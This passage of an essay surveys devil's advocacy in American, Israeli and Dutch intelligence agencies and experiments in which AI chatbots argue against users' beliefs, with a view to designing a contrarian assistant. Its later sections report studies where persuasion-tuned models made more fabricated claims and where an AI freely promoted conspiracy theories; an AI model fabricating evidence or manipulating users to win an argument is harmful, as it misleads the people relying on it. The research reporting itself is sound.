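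Jack Davis, a CIA analyst and teacher for half a century, used the episode to illustrate confirmation bias in an essay that Bruce (2016) reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*. A supervisor later explained that his analysts had decided not to panic until they saw a certain sign. When they saw it, they decided to wait for a second, and then a third, by which time the war had begun. The chairman of the warning committee was twice ready to raise the alarm, but both times he deferred to the CIA's Middle East experts because they had studied the region for much longer.

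### Colby's trial advocates

William Colby had been director of the CIA for a month when the war began. He wrote to Kissinger that the agencies must somehow make "an automatic challenge" to the consensus part of their analysis. His staff made similar recommendations that December, noting that everyone wanted such a mechanism but would argue about the details.

General Daniel Graham, Colby's deputy for coordinating the agencies, began using devil's advocates before anyone had settled the details. In January 1974 he had a staff member play the role at a meeting of China analysts. By November the staff had used trial advocates three times, once on a paper about détente, the Soviet policy of easing tension with the West. Graham thought the role might suit estimates that the agencies had approved unanimously year after year. The advocate's dissent could go in an annex, clearly labelled as artificial.

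Colby's staff then asked current and former managers about a permanent arrangement, and most opposed it. Many said analysts and their supervisors should question judgements while drafting a paper, which would leave an advocate little to do. Some papers also had to reach the White House too quickly for another round of argument.

A more basic complaint was that the role was artificial. Critics thought an advocate would take increasingly extreme positions, partly because he and everyone else knew he was acting. Nemeth's later experiments, in which scripted advocates did worse than sincere dissenters, support the concern about acting. They couldn't test whether advocates become more extreme, because hers had to follow the script.

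Managers also worried about readers. One official asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a second position that analysts had no reason to think correct. George Carver, who supervised the officers responsible for national estimates, thought it would confuse policymakers. He added that majorities are sometimes wrong, but it is rash to assume they always are. His objection applies directly to a contrarian assistant and much less to a corrective one.

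Richard Shryock, whose division had carried out the interviews, thought the challenge should instead go to the analysts, to remind them of things they had overlooked or unconsciously suppressed. He thought the challenger should be someone who didn't share their preconceptions or read all the daily reporting. Keeping the challenge among analysts would avoid confusing policymakers, but the only people to hear it would be those most committed to the original judgement.

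In their study, the staff set out options ranging from an occasional challenger to an office as large as Carver's. They admitted that the options managers found most acceptable were the ones least likely to have any real effect.

General Samuel Wilson, who had succeeded Graham, sent Colby a compromise in February 1975. Carver would normally appoint an advocate only if a paper met at least one of three conditions:

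- it was unusually significant for American interests and policies
- it contained clearly controversial judgements
- it made estimates that would probably do serious harm to American policy if they were wrong.

The advocate would be a senior officer who followed the paper from beginning to end and sought out other dissenters. If a mistake could cause very serious damage, he and the officer in charge of the paper would also report in writing to Colby or the board of agency heads.

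No known record shows that Colby made a decision. In 1977 the CIA gave part of the job to a panel of an ambassador, a retired general and an academic, who reviewed important papers. In 1982 the panel described the record of devil's advocacy as mixed and recommended trying it on one or two subjects, although Graham was already running trials in 1974.

### Team B

The best-known American attempt at organised disagreement began in August 1975, when the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of advisers from outside the agencies, asked for a rival analysis of Soviet strategic weapons. Many conservatives then believed the CIA was underestimating the Soviet threat. The CIA's director, William Colby, put the request off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it in 1976.

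Three contests covered Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. In each, Team A consisted of analysts already working on that year's estimate, and Bush and a committee of the board chose Team B. The teams on air defences and missile accuracy worked together constructively and without publicity. The Team B on objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, wrote a long polemic against the CIA's analysts, and it was promptly leaked.

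Rival teams therefore don't have to become hostile. The technical teams could argue about measurements, while Pipes's team argued about what Soviet leaders wanted, a question that left more room for politics. The teams also had different members, so the subject may not fully explain the difference in hostility.

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who developed many of the methods that analysts now use, remembered the affair as "predictable failure and entrenched warfare". The affair also shows that a challenger can be biased in one direction. Pipes's team argued that the CIA was too relaxed about the Soviet Union, and nobody organised a team to argue that it was too alarmed.

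### From the Red Cell to Directive 203

Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, CIA director George Tenet ordered that a small unit called the Red Cell be set up. Its job was to think unconventionally and provoke thought, not to give authoritative judgements. Colleagues could therefore ignore it more easily than an office that contradicted their papers, but they could also accept it more easily.

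The Red Cell had reached report number 107 by March 2003, the month the United States invaded Iraq. Two declassified papers from that month consider what might happen if Saddam Hussein accepted exile. The more important question was whether he had weapons of mass destruction, and the agencies had wrongly concluded in 2002 that he did. According to Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the failure, nobody commissioned a devil's advocate or a red team to attack that conclusion. One CIA weapons analyst later acknowledged accepting the conclusion and expecting to find a case for each suspected weapon. An agency can evidently have an office for unconventional thinking and still fail to challenge its most important assumption.

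In 2005 the presidential commission on the Iraq intelligence failure called for a formal system of "explicitly contrarian" analysis by groups "licensed to be troublesome". It wanted these groups to take truly contrary positions, and criticised the Team B exercise for only pushing towards a harder line.

The agencies' general rules were milder. In 2007, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American analysts, called for them to include alternatives where appropriate and use structured techniques where possible. The current version, amended in 2022, requires them to analyse plausible alternative hypotheses, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024). This costs less than a separate office and causes fewer quarrels, but analysts still decide which alternatives are plausible, and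 in 1973 the experts considered war and judged it implausible.

### Israel's Ipcha Mistabra

Israel went further than the United States. In 1974, after an official inquiry into the 1973 surprise attack, its military intelligence directorate set up a Department of Control to check and contradict other branches' assessments. According to Al Majalla's *How Israel misread Hamas*, the department's nickname is an Aramaic phrase meaning "the opposite turned out to be true", usually written Ipcha Mistabra in English.

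Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, describes an Israeli office that regularly criticised intelligence analysts' products and wrote papers arguing against them. It also covered sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thought unlikely. Its memos went directly to the head of military intelligence and to all major decision makers, so the analysts couldn't block them. The staff were experienced officers with a reputation for original thinking, and the analysts respected them.

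Kuperwasser had run the research division until 2006, so the office had spent five years criticising his staff's work. His praise is therefore more interesting than praise from a member of the office, though he was also defending the directorate against critics who wanted to reform it.

Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo disputing her own department's conclusions. Kuperwasser says senior officers did not criticise analysts for writing these memos, but that analysts seldom wrote them. He suggests the official assessments may already have included the analysts' opinions. Analysts may instead have doubted that they could dissent without being criticised, or not wanted to disagree openly with close colleagues.

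#### Friction with analysts and dependence on the chief

The history by Sternberg and colleagues, who had access to internal documents, gives a more mixed picture. *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of the book from INSS, a research institute in Tel Aviv, describes five decades of achievements, failures and reorganisations. The office tried to make people less certain, which damaged its relations with the research division and made it harder for the office to keep working. Analysts could also reply that the critics had missed details or didn't know what had already been said.

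Analysts also often wrote their arguments vaguely or mixed several together, so the office first had to work out what to attack. A contrarian assistant will have the same problem with a user who says that a business plan "should probably be fine".

Sternberg and colleagues recommend combining confrontation with conversation, so that analysts feel the critic is helping them. They also find that the office worked better when the head of military intelligence trusted the person running it. That finding is the judgement of people close to the office, not a measurement, but it points to an awkward feature of the job, since the office got its authority from the organisation whose beliefs it was supposed to undermine. Attempts to set up similar bodies in Israel's other two intelligence services, the Mossad and the Shin Bet, failed.

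The office's methods also changed with its leaders. Sternberg and colleagues note that many leaders wrote or lectured about how to do the work, and that each brought a personal style to it. Anyone evaluating "the Israeli model" would therefore have to specify the period.

In one well-documented case, a missile hit an Israeli warship during the 2006 war with the Lebanese group Hezbollah. The crew had not switched on the ship's anti-missile system because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had anti-ship missiles. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs, a university blog, the devil's advocate had correctly argued from reports that Hezbollah had such missiles from Iran, but this did not change what the crew did.

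#### The warnings of September 2023

By 2023 the office was much smaller. Tamir Hayman, a former intelligence chief, had turned it into a civilian body, and Hanauer and Connell report that it consisted of one civilian and a few reservists. They consider this too few to test assessments of all the threats Israel faced.

Israeli leaders believed that Hamas, which governed Gaza, wanted calm. The head of the office says he challenged this belief four times in the weeks before Hamas attacked on 7 October. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, he sent notes to senior military and political decision makers on 21 and 26 September. He also made his case at an annual strategy meeting on 26 September and at a discussion in front of the head of military intelligence the next day.

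He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because the strategic situation was turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and Hamas's rival, the Palestinian Authority, was showing signs of recovery. A headline on the original television report quotes him as imagining "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts". The published extracts don't give a date or predict an invasion by thousands of fighters.

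This account comes from a letter he wrote on 3 December, two months after the attack, when he had good reason to stress that he had been right. Still, he gave exact dates and said that many people had received the notes, so a false claim would have been easy to expose. Hanauer and Connell's account relies on the same press reports, so it doesn't independently confirm his.

They conclude that the warnings went unheeded, and doubt that a larger staff would have helped. Other dissenters had no more success. Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for a large attack, and a sergeant warned senior officers that Hamas was training to carry it out. A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." Soldiers who watched the border reported people with maps examining the fence and digging holes beside it. One commander threatened a soldier with court martial if she kept talking about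 it.

These soldiers were sincere, and they had more direct evidence than the devil's advocate did, so the insincerity of his role can't be the main reason leaders were unprepared. It may have contributed, since an official whose job is to argue the opposite is easy to discount even when he means it, but no published evidence shows that leaders ignored him for that reason.

It would have been reasonable to discount the office's warnings somewhat, because it wrote regularly about unlikely disasters. A reader can't tell how much weight to give one warning without knowing how many earlier ones were false alarms. Suppose that an attack comes in one month out of 100, and that the office warns before 80% of attacks but also in 10% of quiet months. A warning then multiplies the odds of an attack by eight, from 1:99 to 8:99, which makes an attack about 7% likely. A commander who heard this warning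 would have been right to think that an attack probably wasn't coming, but he should still have sent more troops to the border, because a 7% chance of such an attack is far too high to leave it lightly guarded.

Someone using an AI assistant can make the same mistake by asking only whether an objection has changed her mind. If she is about to sign a shop lease, an objection that leaves her 90% sure of her decision may still justify asking for a break clause.

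### The Dutch devil's advocate

Dutch military intelligence introduced its own devil's advocate in 2008. Alexander Claver and Huibert van de Meeberg studied its work up to 2020 as a form of quality assurance, a more modest aim than preventing surprise attacks. Quality is also easier to assess, because a reviewer can check whether a paper considered alternatives without waiting to see what happens.

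The history by Sternberg and colleagues also covers the Dutch, American and British cases. According to INSS, reviewers in these countries examined agencies' working methods and organisation as well as their conclusions.

### Structured analytic techniques

Structured analytic techniques are step-by-step procedures that intelligence analysts use to expose assumptions and test alternatives. Devil's advocacy is one of them. Another is the key assumptions check, in which analysts list what their argument takes for granted and look for evidence against each item. In a "what if" exercise, they suppose that an unexpected event has happened and work out how it could have come about, much as in a premortem.

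Heuer designed the analysis of competing hypotheses to counter the tendency to favour one explanation. The analyst lists all the plausible explanations, then marks in a table whether each piece of evidence fits each one. She prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. Here is how a CIA analyst might have filled in the table in early October 1973.

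| Evidence | An exercise | Defence against Israel | An attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt and Syria are moving forces towards Israeli lines | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A Syrian officer says his army fears an Israeli attack | Doesn't fit | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| Egypt has not rebuilt its air force | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |

The first row shows the technique's strength. Troop movements fit all three explanations, so they should not have reassured anyone who believed in an exercise. But the table as a whole points to defence, which was wrong. The third row counts against an attack only if Egypt needed an air force to attack. The technique organises the analyst's judgements but does not correct them, so she would have had to question that assumption before filling in the table.

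#### How often analysts use them

American agencies adopted the techniques widely after the Iraq failure but did little to find out whether they worked. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND pilot study by Artner, Girven and Bruce, reviewed three small samples of finished intelligence papers. It found signs of the techniques in 18 of 63 papers, including 6 of 29 long CIA assessments, 4 of 14 National Intelligence Council papers and 8 of 20 papers from a mixed sample. Alternative scenarios were the most common technique. One paper set a Team A against a Team B, and none of the 18 mentioned a devil's advocate, although analysts may have used one without saying so.

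The papers that used the techniques covered a wider range of outcomes, while most of the others assumed that current trends would continue. This is encouraging but unsurprising, since a paper built around alternative scenarios covers more outcomes almost by definition. Artner and colleagues made these judgements themselves and didn't check whether the papers were accurate. They also thought many of the papers that used none of the techniques were excellent.

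Almost all the interviewees said that many analysts found the techniques too slow. Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, casts some doubt on that explanation. A third of the 80 analysts he surveyed at one American agency never used the techniques. Analysts who had training in them, or thought them valuable, were more likely to use them, but time pressure made no significant difference. Perhaps busy analysts mention time because it is more polite than saying they don't think the techniques help.

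#### Tests of competing hypotheses

Early experiments had mixed results. Artner and colleagues describe two experiments with military analysts, published in 2000. Structured hypothesis testing made answers much more accurate in one and had little effect in the other. In 2004 the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, found that the analysis of competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias, but only among people with no professional background in intelligence.

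Later experiments were less favourable. In 2019 Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel published a test with 50 intelligence analysts, some of whom used the technique on a problem with a correct probabilistic answer. The analysts taught the technique did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and there was some sign that it made judgements less consistent and less accurate. The same year, Martha Whitesmith found that the technique did not significantly reduce confirmation bias on an invented intelligence problem. In 2020 Christopher Karvetski and Mandel tested it with evidence of varying reliability. People who used it were no better at giving coherent probabilities than people who used no technique.

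Reviewers have disagreed about which techniques the evidence supports. A systematic review in Coulthart's dissertation, which drew on a sample of more than 2,000 studies, found moderate to strong evidence for brainstorming, devil's advocacy and the analysis of competing hypotheses. A 2023 review of the same three techniques found support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy but none for the analysis of competing hypotheses.

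The dates probably explain much of this, because Coulthart finished before the experiments of 2019 and 2020. In his own results, weighing evidence well seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, although the technique's main purpose is to look for contrary evidence. His experiment had only 21 students, but later, larger studies point the same way. The evidence so far better supports the 2023 verdict.

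This weakens the case for an assistant that only leads users through a table of hypotheses. The table can't help much if the user decides with her usual bias which evidence fits. An assistant that also questioned her entries might help more.

Both reviews support devil's advocacy, but that is weaker evidence about intelligence agencies than it seems. The studies behind the 2023 verdict are mostly management experiments like Schwenk and Cosier's, which used students and business problems. Artner and colleagues cite other academic studies where devil's advocates didn't get people to re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident.

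### What case histories cannot show

Experiments matter because the agencies' history is a poor test. If an objection persuades a government to reinforce its border and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the objection prevented an attack or raised a false alarm, and the agency will usually keep the papers secret. When an attack succeeds, inquiries and journalists search for every ignored warning. The published record therefore contains many devil's advocates who were ignored and few who changed a decision.

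Davis wrote that analysts usually keep their original judgement after a challenge, but that the exercise is still worthwhile if it makes them re-examine their argument. Sometimes it leads them to collect different information or express less confidence. Sternberg and colleagues likewise judge Israel's office by whether it made analysts compete and sharpen their reasoning, not by whether its own predictions came true. These standards are reasonable, but they make it very hard for the office to fail. An outsider would want to see drafts from before and after a challenge, preferably alongside similar drafts that nobody had challenged.

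These reforms are also hard to judge because they followed disasters. Israel created its office after the surprise of 1973, Tenet created the Red Cell after September 2001, and the 2005 commission followed the mistake about Iraq. Disasters on this scale are rare, so the years after one will usually look better whatever an agency changes, which is another example of regression to the mean.

Governments also tend to carry out only part of a reform. Roll's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel?* finds that Israel's errors of assessment led to repeated reviews, but that institutions resisted large changes and politicians did not insist on them. When another failure follows a partly adopted reform, it is unclear whether the idea was bad or was never fully tried.

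For the same reasons, the October 2023 attack doesn't prove that Israel's devil's advocate office was useless, but it does show that getting a broadly correct warning to senior leaders is not enough.

### Choices that recur in the agencies' designs

Most of the American proposals reserved the devil's advocate for selected cases. Wilson's conditions depended on the importance of a paper and the consequences of a mistake. Davis recommended challenges on issues where an error would be especially serious, usually after an agency's analysts had reached a strong consensus. Israel's office operated continuously, and its staff had to choose between covering many topics thinly and knowing a few well. A contrarian assistant intervenes even more broadly than any of these bodies, because it objects to trivial opinions as readily as to dangerous ones. It could instead save its objections for decisions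 that are consequential and hard to reverse, especially when the user seems very sure.

A devil's advocate needs enough independence to say unwelcome things, but complete independence makes him easy to exclude. The Israeli office depended on the trust of the intelligence chief. Pipes's Team B was independent of the CIA's analysts, who could dismiss it as a political attack. An assistant has less independence than either, because the user whose opinion it challenges can change its instructions or turn it off.

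Critics need access to evidence as much as they need freedom to speak. Shryock hoped that an outsider would benefit from not reading everything, but critics who know too little lose the argument on details. According to INSS, the Israeli office has found it harder to keep up as the amount of information has grown while its staff has remained tiny in comparison. Software could process far more than one civilian and a few reservists can read, but only what the user or agency gave it. Someone who describes a plan to an assistant will probably leave out the facts she has already explained away.

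The agencies have done least to make anyone answer the objections. Wilson's plan would have sent the director the most serious disputes in writing. Davis suggested that managers ask their analysts what new evidence would change their key assumptions, then have them review all the evidence as if those assumptions had changed. An assistant could ask its user to do the same, although it has no authority to insist on a reply. Kuperwasser describes memos that reached every major decision maker, but mentions no rule requiring them to explain why they disagreed.

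At 3:30 in the morning, about three hours before Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, an aide woke the Israeli chief of staff, Herzi Halevi. Halevi then told military intelligence to re-examine its information, this time doubting that Hamas wanted to avoid war. Hanauer and Connell know of no earlier request by a senior leader for an alternative analysis of Gaza.

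## Conversations in which an AI presents counterevidence

People talking to a chatbot often say straight away which part of its argument they disagree with and why, whereas an intelligence agency that sends a general a memo can't make him do so. The chatbot can then answer the reasons they gave. Since 2024 researchers have tested such conversations with chatbots on tens of thousands of people. In most of these experiments the AI argued against beliefs that experts reject, or for a political position the researchers had chosen. The results are therefore a better guide to how an assistant should present facts than to whether it should disagree with everything.

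### The 2024 conspiracy dialogues

Psychologists had often argued that conspiracy beliefs are almost immune to evidence because they satisfy a need for certainty or control. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. People can believe the same theory for different reasons, which a standard rebuttal may not address.

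In their experiments, participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model since superseded, wrote a short summary of each theory, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only those who leaned towards believing their theory continued. Some discussed it with the model, which was given their reasons and told to talk them out of it. A randomly chosen control group discussed an unrelated topic with the same model. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. After three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes, participants rated the summary again.

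In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% among people who discussed their theory and by 1% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the scale. In the second experiment, which changed some of the questions, the difference was 12.3 points. A 21% fall takes someone from 80 to about 63, so most people still leaned towards their theory afterwards. But 27% of those who discussed their theory in the first experiment ended below 50, compared with 2% of the control group.

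The effect also had not changed significantly when the researchers contacted people from the first experiment again, ten days and two months after the conversation. Assuming that the 14% who didn't reply had all returned to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 points.

Belief fell least among people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world. It fell by only 5.8 points more than in the control group, and the margin of error was almost as large as that difference. Belief also fell less among people with little trust in AI or in institutions. An assistant will probably have the most trouble with the beliefs that users most want to defend, though these conversations still had some effect on such beliefs.

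*Science*, which published the study, issued an expression of concern in 2026. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules for participants inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to their public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of the original 2,190. They still report a fall of about 20% that lasted two months. The more detailed numbers above come from the original analysis and may change slightly.

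Independent replication is more reassuring than a corrected dataset. Brendan Nyhan, known for his work on the backfire effect, said he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

Researchers have also tried the method on newly adopted conspiracy theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment that began days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024. Some Democrats thought the attack was fake, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. After five turns with an AI, believers were 0.38 standard deviations less convinced than people who had discussed something else or read a fact sheet. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots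 can counter such theories before they become entrenched.

### Removing the facts or the rapport

In a conversation like this, people get facts, but also politeness and tireless attention. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand ran eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people to find out which of these mattered.

Most of the changes made little difference. The AI still reduced belief when participants knew it was trying to change their minds, when the researchers asked them to debate it, when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade, and when it kept its explanations short. It failed only when the researchers told it to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

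An assistant should therefore offer specific evidence instead of a general challenge. Suppose a man's journey to work now takes longer, and he concludes that his city's new cycle lanes have slowed traffic. The assistant could show him journey times from before and after the lanes were built, ideally for his own route, because asking "Have you considered that you might be wrong?" would give him nothing to examine.

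The AI also remained effective when it announced its aim, which is encouraging because users of a contrarian assistant will know that it is trying to change their minds. This experiment suggests that knowing this alone does not stop people from listening. But these participants had only one conversation with the AI, about a belief that was probably false.

Rapport seems to matter less than one might expect. David Rand described a follow-up in which the AI left out the politeness and friendly remarks and worked just as well, according to Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024). He didn't expect outright rudeness to work. Leaving out friendliness is much milder than insulting someone, so the result doesn't support making an assistant hostile.

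### Whether it helps that the source is an AI

People might accept correction from an AI more easily because it has no obvious political side and they don't lose face by admitting a mistake to it. Two experiments tested this by changing what participants believed about the AI's identity while keeping its instructions the same.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. They also varied whether the AI wrote in a human-like way. Neither change made a significant difference to how much participants' confidence in their beliefs fell. It fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and by 5 points for other beliefs that most experts reject, such as pseudoscientific claims.

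More than 40% of the people in each group left before finishing. It's impossible to tell from this figure how many left because of the disagreement, since people abandon online surveys for many reasons and no group had a more agreeable conversation for comparison.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found a different result when people discussed conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Confidence in the theories fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 among people who thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

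This was the opposite of what Ballot and colleagues had expected. Participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human and as a greater threat to their freedom. The difference in perceived neutrality accounted for part of the difference in persuasion, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether threatened freedom did too. However, participants gave these ratings after the conversation, so being persuaded may have led them to rate their partner more favorably.

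The size of the gap is also uncertain because the researchers left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. They resembled the other participants in age, education and initial belief, but they may have been more suspicious in general, and equally suspicious people remained in the AI group. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may care more about the source when the subject is their health, and that attitudes to chatbots may have soured since the earlier experiment. Together, the two experiments give no reason to think that people are more willing to accept a correction because it comes from an AI.

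### Conversation compared with a written message

The largest experiments concern political opinions rather than conspiracy theories. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. The models tried to persuade participants to adopt the position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

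In the British experiments, a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more than the message did. With GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 more. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor customised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments are better suited to detecting a gain of about three points because of their size, but even in them the message moved opinions about two-thirds as far as the conversation.

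Information about the user made the models only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the user's initial opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age and party. Together these methods added only 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. This seems to conflict with the 2024 idea that evidence works best when it addresses a person's own reasons. But every model could respond to what users wrote during the conversation, so the extra information may have added little to what the models would have learned anyway.

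These changes of opinion faded more than the changes in conspiracy beliefs. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The participants may have heard the other side again in the meantime, since newspapers publish arguments about public sector pay far more often than about who killed John F. Kennedy. If an assistant disputes a user's political opinion only once, much of the effect may fade.

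### More facts and less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also instructed their models to persuade in different ways. One instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Others recommended storytelling, appeals to the person's moral values, or plenty of facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, scoring 2.3 points higher than the instruction simply to be persuasive.

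A later experiment suggests that the quantity of information is important too. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to argue about British policy in typed conversations. They paid the debaters to prepare and offered cash prizes, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

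The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and writing speed. Its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared, and it was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted version. These results are compatible with the finding in *Just the facts* that a concise AI still worked, because a concise reply can be much longer than 50 words and a less persuasive AI can still have an effect.

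Election research offers similar evidence that information can persuade people. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that the chatbots in this experiment and in Hackenburg and colleagues' work persuaded people with large amounts of information, some of it fabricated, rather than with tailored arguments.

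Fabrication is a serious problem for any assistant designed to change minds. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims from their 2025 conversations and found that training methods and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes this as a trade-off.

But this doesn't prove that false claims persuade people better than true ones. A model that has to keep making factual claims may run out of accurate ones and start to exaggerate or invent. If so, the larger number of claims increases persuasion, and the errors are a by-product. An assistant could then be more accurate, though somewhat less persuasive, by making fewer claims.

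*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether the truth has an advantage. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that was free to lie and argued either for or against the theory. Both versions changed average belief substantially, and the true side had no consistent advantage. People rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative, and said they trusted AI more after talking to it.

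When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. A rule like this would also make a contrarian assistant less persuasive whenever its user was right, because the assistant would have fewer good objections to offer. The car buyer's case showed that this is desirable.

Users can't be expected to catch the errors while they chat. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was badly wrong. People were more sceptical when they had tools for checking its claims. An assistant that disagrees should therefore make its main facts easy to check, preferably by linking to their sources.

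### Questions or assertions

Some people who try to change minds prefer to ask questions. In street epistemology, for example, the questioner avoids debate and asks how someone reached a belief and whether that is a reliable way to find the truth. If a woman is sure that a herbal remedy cured her cold, the questioner might ask how long her colds usually last without it.

When researchers gave a chatbot this role, believers in conspiracy theories became less convinced after talking to it, but so did believers who only reflected on their uncertainties without a chatbot. The questions may work by making people think, which is consistent with older research on considering the opposite. A drawback is that people with true beliefs may be just as unable to justify them, and the method gives them no way to learn that they were right.

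One of the strategies tested in the 2025 British experiments was deep canvassing, in which a campaigner asks about people's own experiences and listens without judging them. It was less persuasive than instructing the AI to provide information. Campaigners usually practise deep canvassing face to face, so an AI may be a poor test of it, but the result does not support the idea that an assistant should ask questions instead of stating facts. The assistant could still ask a question first to find out which facts are relevant.

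### Acknowledging the user's point

The AI could also acknowledge what the user has said before disagreeing. In *Conversational Receptiveness* (2020), Michael Yeomans, Julia Minson and colleagues trained an algorithm to identify the language that makes people seem willing to engage with opposing views. People who seem receptive acknowledge the other person's argument, point out areas of agreement and hedge some of their claims. They use fewer negative words such as "not", and fewer explanatory words such as "because" and "therefore", which can sound like a lecture.

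When the researchers taught people to write this way, readers considered them better partners for future discussions and found their messages more persuasive. This is promising evidence about reactance and exit, but weaker evidence about belief, because people can call a message persuasive without changing their minds.

*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which some people in divisive political chats had an AI assistant that suggested better ways to word their messages. Their partners thought the conversations went better, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither side's policy positions changed, though the assistant wasn't trying to change them. The experiment shows that better wording can improve a conversation without making it more persuasive.

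An assistant can't follow all the advice on receptive language. It needs words like "because" to explain evidence, and it would mislead people if it hedged a well-established fact to sound modest. But it can acknowledge a true part of the user's argument without being any less accurate. If the man who dislikes the cycle lanes has timed his journey properly, the assistant can accept his figure and then ask whether other routes changed too.

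### Persuasive or combative rhetoric

Thitaree Tanprasert and colleagues tested a more hostile style in *Debate Chatbots to Facilitate Critical Thinking on YouTube* (2024). Their 36 participants watched videos on a topic and then debated it with chatbots. Some chatbots used persuasive rhetoric, while others were eristic, meaning they argued to win. The persuasive chatbots did more to make participants re-examine their own arguments, but the difference was only just statistically significant. Participants mostly kept their opinions.

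The chatbots also presented themselves as members of the participant's own social group or of another one. Participants thought more critically when the chatbot was from another group, perhaps because they expected to disagree and so took more care over their answers. The study had few participants, so this result needs repeating before anyone designs an assistant around it.

*Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), a correlational study, asked Americans to use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change. People found its replies somewhat more credible when the wording was more positive, but their existing views mattered more. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus gave higher ratings. Tone is worth getting right because courtesy takes little effort, but nobody has shown that it can replace evidence.

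### One voice or a staged debate

An assistant could also avoid taking a side by staging an argument between several characters. In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a system where AI characters with different perspectives debate a controversial question the user chooses, such as whether abortion bans should be illegal. Each participant used both this system and an ordinary search system.

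The researchers used eye tracking to measure how much attention people gave to material that agreed or disagreed with their opinions, because people may not notice or admit that they skim opposing arguments. The debates reduced this bias in attention more than the search system did, and also left people less convinced of their initial beliefs. In interviews and other feedback, people described the debates as engaging, which may be why they read more of the opposing material.

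However, the two systems differed in more than the number of voices, since one generated a lively conversation and the other retrieved documents. A single AI presenting both sides might have done just as well, but the experiment didn't test this. People can also look at an opposing argument without being persuaded by it, as the 1979 death penalty experiment showed.

A staged debate is attractive for users who dislike being contradicted, because the characters argue with each other and not with the user. But if the facts overwhelmingly favour one side, a debate between equally confident characters can make the question seem more open than it is. The format suits a question about values, such as abortion, better than the mistaken belief that vaccines contain microchips.

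### Warnings that the AI favours the other side

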